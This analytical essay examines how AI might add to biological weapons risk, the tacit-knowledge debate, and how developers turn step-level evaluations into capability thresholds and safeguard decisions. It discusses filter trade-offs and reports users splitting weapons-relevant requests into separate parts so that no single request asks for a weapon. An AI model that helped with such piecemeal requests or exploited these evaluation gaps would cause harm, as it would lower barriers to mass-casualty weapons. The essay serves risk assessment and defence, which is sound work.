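In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Aidan Peppin and colleagues applied similar reasoning to language models. They reviewed the evidence available in December 2024 and knew of no empirical study that connected AI's help with information to success at later steps. They argued that an attack might remain unlikely even if chatbots made information much easier to get, because the attacker would still need materials, training and a laboratory. They recommended "whole-chain" analysis, which follows the effect of AI through every stage, instead of relying solely on tests of what models can do in biology.

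Their conclusion that the models of the time posed no immediate risk no longer applies to current AI. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that OpenAI had reversed its assessment by April 2025. Later trials also found clear gains on written work. But researchers have only partly supplied the missing link, because Active Site's laboratory trial covered only part of the pathway.

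How reassuring the argument is also depends on who the attacker is. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. This is a good reason to think that information alone would not get most novices very far. But those 30,000 have already passed the barriers that would stop a novice. Presumably almost none of them want to carry out an attack, but if one did, help with a single remaining difficulty could matter a great deal, and a trial with novices cannot measure that effect.

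### The same gain for two people

Imagine two people who each have to complete the same five unnamed steps. One is weak everywhere, with a 0.2 chance of success at every step. The other has a 0.9 chance at four of the steps and a 0.2 chance at the remaining one. AI raises the chance of success at that one step from 0.2 to 0.6 for both people and has no other effect. Multiplying the chances, as in the product model, gives these results:

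| | Weak everywhere | Weak at one step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at each of the other four steps | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chance of finishing without AI | 0.03% | 13% |
| Chance of finishing with AI | 0.1% | 39% |
| Extra successes in 10,000 attempts | About 6 | About 2,600 |

A trial of that step alone would show the same threefold uplift for both people. Their chances of finishing also triple, so comparing ratios would not distinguish them. But the help adds about 410 times as many successes for the person with one weakness. It would add as many successes among people who are weak everywhere only if there were about 410 of them for each person with one weakness, all trying equally often.

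The comparison changes if AI helps with every step. If it raised the first person's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6 at all five steps, their chance of finishing would rise from 0.03% to 7.8%, a 243-fold increase. A trial of the whole workflow is the better test of whether AI can do that for a novice. For someone who is weak at only one step, the important question is whether AI helps with that step.

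Some people are in the second position because of their training. *Bio hazards*, a press article, reports that many researchers, including Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, worry particularly about people with some expertise. The earlier version of Brent and McKelvey's paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025), criticizes existing benchmarks for overlooking how AI can help people who are already skilled.

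A person who is bad at one step may find a colleague, a company or an AI agent to do it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a team at RAND has been exploring how agents lower the expertise that biological work requires. If an agent does the step itself, a trial that measures only people's own skill would miss the change.

Delegating a step still requires handing the work over and taking it back, and either can fail. Suppose a specialist would raise the chance of success at the weak step from 0.2 to 0.9, but each of these two handovers succeeds only 60% of the time. The effective chance is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.32, so the gain is 1.6-fold rather than 4.5-fold. Olvera makes the same point without numbers, arguing that someone who outsources one part of the work still faces the rest, including work that she thinks no legitimate automated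 laboratory would accept. She assumes that such laboratories will be properly regulated, although the rules are not yet in place. She also considers it harder to track how partial capabilities interact than to track any one of them.

Ordinary joins between steps also reduce the value of help on one step. If the person with one weakness had a 0.7 chance of getting each of the four joins right, AI would raise the chance of finishing from 3% to 9%, instead of from 13% to 39%. The gain is still threefold, but AI adds only about a quarter as many successes. This is the arithmetic behind Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection, and it makes a gain on one step matter less for everyone.

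Retrying can also change how much help on one step matters. Someone with a 20% chance of success per attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If the person who was weak everywhere could make ten attempts at four of the steps but only one at the fifth, they would resemble the person with one weakness. Help with the fifth step would then raise their chance of completing the whole workflow far more than if they had only one attempt at every step. If they could retry the fifth step just as easily, retrying would provide most of the improvement that AI could provide there.

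These figures overstate a persistent attacker's chances, because real attempts are seldom independent and some failures go unnoticed until much later. Each attempt also uses time and materials and increases the risk of discovery. The staff of the Soviet plant needed years, even though they could try again as often as they liked and had no police to fear.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement is about whether a language model can supply the skills an attacker lacks. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Brent and McKelvey argue that assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier to attackers may create a false sense of security.

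Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no formal expertise but did the complex chemical work needed to build the bomb he used in 2011. They also note that scientists have documented difficult laboratory work with viruses, which suggests that much of it can be put into words. From such cases, they drew up a list of "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a language model can describe. They then held long dialogues with three models from 2024 and judged the models' guidance on a laboratory test case to be accurate.

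In the Norwegian case, one determined person learned to do hard technical work without the usual training, but the case doesn't show how many others tried and failed. The work was also in chemistry, and Olvera points out that a little contamination usually matters less there than in biology, where unwanted organisms multiply. Because the bomber managed without a language model, his case weakens the argument that the need for tacit knowledge is a protection, but it gives no reason to think that AI adds much to other sources.

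Brent and McKelvey's argument therefore bears more on the total danger than on uplift. If tacit knowledge is a weak barrier, attacks are easier than sceptics believe, with or without AI. AI adds much to the danger only if it supplies something people could not easily get elsewhere. The dialogues do not show whether it does, because they had no baseline and nobody had to carry out the advice.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* answers the general argument without naming Brent and McKelvey. In it, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices cannot tell when a model's instructions are wrong, and that even correct instructions do not give anyone laboratory skills or the ability to adapt a procedure to local conditions. Experts can judge the advice better, but they still have to test it in a laboratory.

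She also thinks analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that someone could write down. Some of it is personal, and people may not be aware they have it. Some is spread across a team, so no member has all of it and it tends to be lost when the team breaks up. Some lies in an organisation's habits. No single person can hold all three kinds, and she considers all of them necessary to repeat earlier work. Her argument is persuasive for a programme trying to reproduce another organisation's weapon, but it is less clear that a small group with more modest aims would need as much tacit knowledge.

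Vogel gives an example from open science, a much-discussed experiment published in 2002. It had worked only after the team learned to judge by sight and other senses when one preparation was ready. According to Vogel, people without this know-how failed to repeat the experiment even with free access to the materials and written instructions. The example shows that a published method can be incomplete. A case from 2002 cannot show whether a current model that can examine photographs could supply the missing judgement.

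The laboratory trials give mixed evidence. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people, using fairly basic procedures. The pilot showed no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many had suggested. The pilot could hardly have detected uplift, since AI cannot improve much on a group that is already succeeding.

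Lack of practice evidently did not stop most beginners in Active Site's larger trial from doing cell culture, but nearly all of the beginners failed to complete the whole sequence. The wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found was part of the problem in the AI group, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices cannot check a model's advice.

Both sides can treat tacit knowledge as a partial barrier. Revill and Jefferson, in a paper on bioterrorism, argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of it. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center goes further and lists replacing know-how built up over decades among the things language models can help users do. In *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006), a study of weapons scientists from a facility in Kazakhstan after the Soviet collapse, Vogel argued that existing ideas of tacit knowledge were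 too crude to guide policy, and she called for ways to measure how such knowledge fades when people stop using it. The two sides in the current dispute have no agreed measure of how much know-how a step needs or how much of it a model can replace.

### Hands-on skill and access to a laboratory

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI take a position between the two camps. They separate physical skill, which they call somatic tacit knowledge, from other know-how that is hard to write down. Multiple-choice tests and written trials barely measure physical skill, so someone who thinks it is the main barrier can dismiss most of the evidence that developers publish. But they suspect that this view overstates the importance of physical skill. In their reading, expert virologists do not treat it as substantially more important than other obstacles. High scores on troubleshooting tests should also worry anyone who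 sees tacit knowledge in the broader sense as a barrier.

The other obstacle Ho and Berg discuss is infrastructure. Virologists have pointed out that well-equipped laboratories are expensive to set up and run, and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg think existing evaluations barely test this, if at all. A participant might earn points for a plan to get access to a laboratory without showing that they could carry it out.

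As with skills, how much this barrier matters depends on the actor. Ho and Berg note that many people already have access to such facilities, and that some analysts doubt an attacker would need them. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, quotes McKelvey and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, among others, as writing that the barriers some groups face, such as access to laboratories, are "falling apart". Their claim is about technology in general. If laboratories become easier to access for reasons unrelated to AI, help with the remaining steps becomes more useful even if the models stay the same, because more people will have one weakness instead of several.

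Ho and Berg also conclude from these gaps that a model probably adds little risk if it does badly on tests of biological knowledge, but that a good result is ambiguous because the tests don't cover the physical obstacles.

Ho and Berg expected laboratory trials to help but not to settle the matter. Such a trial could overestimate uplift if the task is too simple or if the researchers provide equipment that an attacker would have to find. It could also underestimate uplift, because a real attacker may have more time and determination than a volunteer. Active Site's trial, completed after Ho and Berg wrote, had both problems. It tested hands-on skill directly but did not address the objection about infrastructure.

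### What historical cases can settle

The historical record resembles an uplift study with no AI group, because it shows in some detail what went wrong for people without language models. Some programmes had money, samples and written instructions and still struggled, so these alone are not enough. The record also gives evaluators a reason to test how steps connect, which tests of separate tasks leave out.

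The historical record of biological weapons programmes cannot show what AI changes. It is also not a very good baseline, because the best-documented programmes belonged to states that wanted weapons on a military scale, and a lone attacker today would have different aims and resources. Cases that stayed secret are missing from the record. To value a gain on one step, one would need to know whether removing a single cause of a programme's failure would have been enough for it to succeed, and historians can seldom determine this when a programme failed for several reasons at once.

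Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel recognised part of this limit in *Anticipating Emerging Biotechnology Threats* (2018), where they argued that gene editing needed its own detailed case studies to establish whether it differed from earlier advances or shared their features. AI needs such case studies for the same reason. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, written after July 2025, Vogel calls the use of AI to develop biological weapons a possible concern that "remains distant", but adds that the technology is at an early stage and will take time to study.

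Other sceptics would give history more weight. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that hypothetical AI scenarios are drawing attention away from the chemical and biological weapons that states have now. They want records of real incidents at the centre of policy, and regret that in 2024 the US government stopped funding a University of Maryland database on non-state actors. Such records would help analysts estimate how many people try and what resources they have, both of which had to be assumed in the comparison of two imagined people. But they will show a change in capability only after someone has used it.

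Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes gathering more direct evidence by observing what working scientists can and cannot do with AI tools, where they get stuck and how they get past it. The chat transcripts and notebooks that Rodriguez and colleagues studied are a start, but they come from novices. Observing trained people would show whether AI helps those who are missing only one skill, and observing a whole project would show whether the help lasts as the work moves from one step to the next.

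## How developers turn step results into risk decisions

An AI developer has to choose a model's safeguards before releasing it, even though the dispute over which gains matter is unresolved. Several developers have therefore committed to applying stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls "if-then" commitments. The condition usually describes someone making a weapon, but most tests a developer can run before release cover single steps, so someone has to judge what the step results imply about the whole pathway.

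### The wording of the thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two capability levels for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it gives novices enough meaningful help, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give, to enable them to create a known threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human.

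Anthropic also has two levels, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It defines both in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single "uplift" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

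| Threshold | Who receives the help | Words about assistance | Words about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help beyond 2021 tools | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enabling, or doing the work alone | A new threat, or a full engineering cycle |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Significant help | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a potentially catastrophic weapon |
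| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Standing in for scarce experts | Designing and deploying a novel weapon from end to end |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in set scenarios | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

None of the definitions gives a number for "meaningful" or "significant". Roughly tripling a novice's chance of finishing the pathway, from 0.03% to 0.1%, could count as significant help, but a reader who focuses on whether the novice is likely to finish would say the model has enabled nothing.

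The thresholds also cover different stages of an attack. OpenAI's High level requires only that a novice can create the threat, whereas Anthropic's CB-1 includes deployment, so a model that helped with everything except release could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. To apply Google DeepMind's wording, evaluators also need to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do, neither of which step tests measure.

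In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described the threat from novel weapons in terms of an outcome, in which moderately resourced actors make and deploy one. That May, Anthropic revised its threshold, CB-2, to track the threat more closely. The threshold now depends on whether a model can functionally replace the rare specialists whose expertise is the main barrier. In the terms of the product model, Anthropic now asks whether AI removes a specific bottleneck.

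That is easier to test, because evaluators can compare a model with specialists, but it may be harder to reach. In February, Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6 partly because it could not give uplift to well-resourced actors producing novel weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but was still below CB-2. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. If the uplift extends to novel weapons, Mythos 5 would have failed the test that Opus 4.6 passed.

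### Claude Opus 4 and the risk Anthropic could not rule out

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a weapon and deploy it.

The threshold then also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic tied it to required safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) describes these as stronger security against model theft and measures aimed narrowly at weapons misuse.

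Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not "clearly rule out" that the model needed them, though it had not concluded that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic cited better results on virus acquisition tasks, more worrying behaviour in sessions with outside experts, and greater skill in using tools. Several outside testers also reported that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested.

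Anthropic combined this evidence by judgement. To be cautious, one team compiled the scores of every version of the model it had tested, not only the final one. Another team criticised the first team's report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, made the decision. Anthropic had used estimates of real-world risk to set the threshold for its human trial, but it described no formula for turning all the results into one probability.

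Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also let a model keep the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if Anthropic could show that its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Opus 4's uplift in the trial was below the level that Anthropic considered a significant added risk, but it was too close to that level to meet this condition.

A simple calculation shows when such a rule makes sense. Let p be the probability that a model is above the threshold, L the cost of releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards, and C the cost of restricting a harmless one. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, they are worth applying when:

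p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a missed danger would do 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary restriction, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Anthropic published no values for this probability or for either harm, so outsiders cannot tell how cautious its decision was.

Step scoring affected Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but keep ASL-2 safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, which it assessed at the same time. In its human trial, the points for individual steps separated the two models. Both would have scored zero if Anthropic had counted only plans without critical failures.

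### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High for biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June, the company had said it expected some of its upcoming models to reach this level.

Most of the biological results in the system card came from tests that the model took on its own, including long written questions about making a biological threat, corrections to laboratory procedures, and troubleshooting. These tests measure skill at separate steps, not the "counterfactual assistance" in OpenAI's definition.

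Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative" thresholds, which mark the scores at which a model may have reached a capability level. It can then commission slower, more detailed work, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to company leadership. As with Opus 4, the rating rested on expert judgement and precaution, not on a calculated probability of an attack.

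OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, like Anthropic's baseline of 2023 tools, stays fixed as models improve but is difficult to reproduce in a trial.

### Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, without firmly finding that the model had reached CB-1. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, published three weeks earlier, Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident that any model passed that threshold. It applied the CB-1 label to Mythos 5.1 because it had already applied it to less capable models.

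Automated tests of single tasks supported the CB-1 label. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on its two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. On a third test, of DNA design, Anthropic's threshold for even a "low" level of concern was meeting all five criteria for all ten targets, and Mythos 5.1 met them for one. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it may pass designs that wouldn't work in reality and fail valid ones.

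The CB-2 verdict depended more on expert judgment. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 on the 0-to-4 uplift scale that Anthropic had used for Mythos Preview. Of the three chemistry experts, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Experts rated the catastrophic scenarios they had developed with the model as largely feasible, but those ratings partly reflect their own skill because they had guided the work.

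Another exercise matched the wording of CB-2 more closely. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the five teams included a plant disease specialist. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell them from the teams without one, and the best team without one beat one of them on every measure.

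The exercise provides some evidence that AI can replace specialist knowledge in written planning, but five teams are too few to establish it. Even if both specialist teams had outscored all three generalist teams, that ranking would occur by chance one time in ten. Seven of nine participants gave the opinion that the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise could not measure uplift because all five teams had the model, leaving no baseline for comparison.

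Anthropic decided against applying CB-2 to Mythos 5.1 because it thought the model's weaknesses would stop it from replacing a rare expert. Mythos 5.1 seldom produced novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, stated guesses as if they were reliable figures, and made mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of these weaknesses.

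Anthropic used step results in nearly opposite ways for the two verdicts. Strong results on some tasks were enough for it to treat a model as CB-1, while serious weaknesses in some areas were enough to keep a model below CB-2. Anthropic presents both as overall judgements, but treating them as strict rules shows how their errors would differ. If any one of three independent tests could trigger CB-1 and each had a 10% false-alarm rate, a harmless model would trigger it 27% of the time. If a serious weakness in any of four areas ruled out CB-2 and evaluators had an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding one in each area, they would clear a dangerous model 34% of the time.

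Comparing each model only with the one before can also hide the total increase across several models (the "boiling frog" problem). Anthropic reduced this risk for Opus 5.5 by running its set of evaluations as well as comparing the model with its predecessor. Two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, also tested the model before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Slow evaluations that rely heavily on experts are hard to repeat at the pace of new releases, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the CB-2 verdict for that model depended heavily on them.

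Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded restrictions on biology as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, even though Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2. Two months earlier, it had given Claude Opus 5 less strict biology filters than Fable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, asked why, since Opus 5 looked marginally better at virology. He suggested that the virology tests were a series of separate steps that did not need a very large model. Anthropic had rated Opus 5 as weaker because of how it handled longer projects, so in that case performance on whole tasks counted for more than step scores.

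The risk a model adds depends on whether its safeguards are working as well as on what it can do. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed this 11-month gap in filtering and made a February verdict less favorable. In February, Anthropic had described the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". By September, it called the risk low, but still not negligible.

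### Industry and EU guidance

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the legal duties in the AI Act. Its description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors in the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of weapons. Because this description lists separate stages, a developer could not easily dismiss help with acquisition just because it had not seen a complete plan succeed.

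The Code lists human uplift studies as one method developers can use, but it does not prescribe a scoring method or a minimum gain. Developers define their own risk levels and must leave a safety margin. Anthropic uses the same CB-1 and CB-2 definitions in the framework it wrote to comply with the Code, so its regulatory threshold still refers to a whole outcome. The Frontier Model Forum also treats uplift trials as one of several methods, along with automated tests and red-teaming, and sets no common figure for dangerous uplift.

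### The costs of acting late or early

A threshold based on the whole pathway can respond late because the chance of finishing changes slowly at first and then quickly. Suppose a pathway has ten independent steps, and successive models raise the chance of success at every step by ten percentage points:

| Chance at each step | Chance of finishing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
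| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

A developer that waited for a 10% chance of finishing the whole plan would not act until the fourth model, and the fifth would more than triple the risk. Step tests would have shown steady progress from the start. Google DeepMind tries to deal with this problem by setting alert thresholds below its main one, to give itself time to prepare safeguards.

A threshold written for novices can also miss help to skilled people. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used its models for research that could support biological weapons. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the company's head of threat intelligence said such users ask for specialised help with one part of a project after another and rarely ask for a weapon. A trial in which novices write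 complete plans would not detect that kind of help.

Anthropic had put lighter rules on models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 because it judged them unable to help a skilled user meaningfully with dangerous research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. It no longer thinks this of its newer models. The cases do not prove that the old threshold failed, because they had no comparison group. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company as saying of the scientists that it could not "assert that they intended harm".

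Acting on step results has a different drawback, because the same steps are part of ordinary biology. Suppose people send a model 10 million legitimate biology questions and 100 dangerous ones. A filter that blocks 99% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the legitimate ones would block 99 dangerous questions and 100,000 legitimate ones, so almost all the blocked questions would be legitimate.

Anthropic has already had to adjust this balance. In 2025, it expected the ASL-3 measures to cause refusals only on "a very narrow set of topics". The safeguards on Fable 5 were much broader, and in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so much of the burden still falls on researchers in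 those fields.

Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations can apply for verified access if the Opus 5.5 safeguards impede their research. This lets a developer restrict a step for the public but keep it open to verified scientists. But verification relies on judging people, and the users in Anthropic's five cases were also working scientists. At least one had links to a military research institute, and Anthropic could not always tell weapons work from vaccine research.
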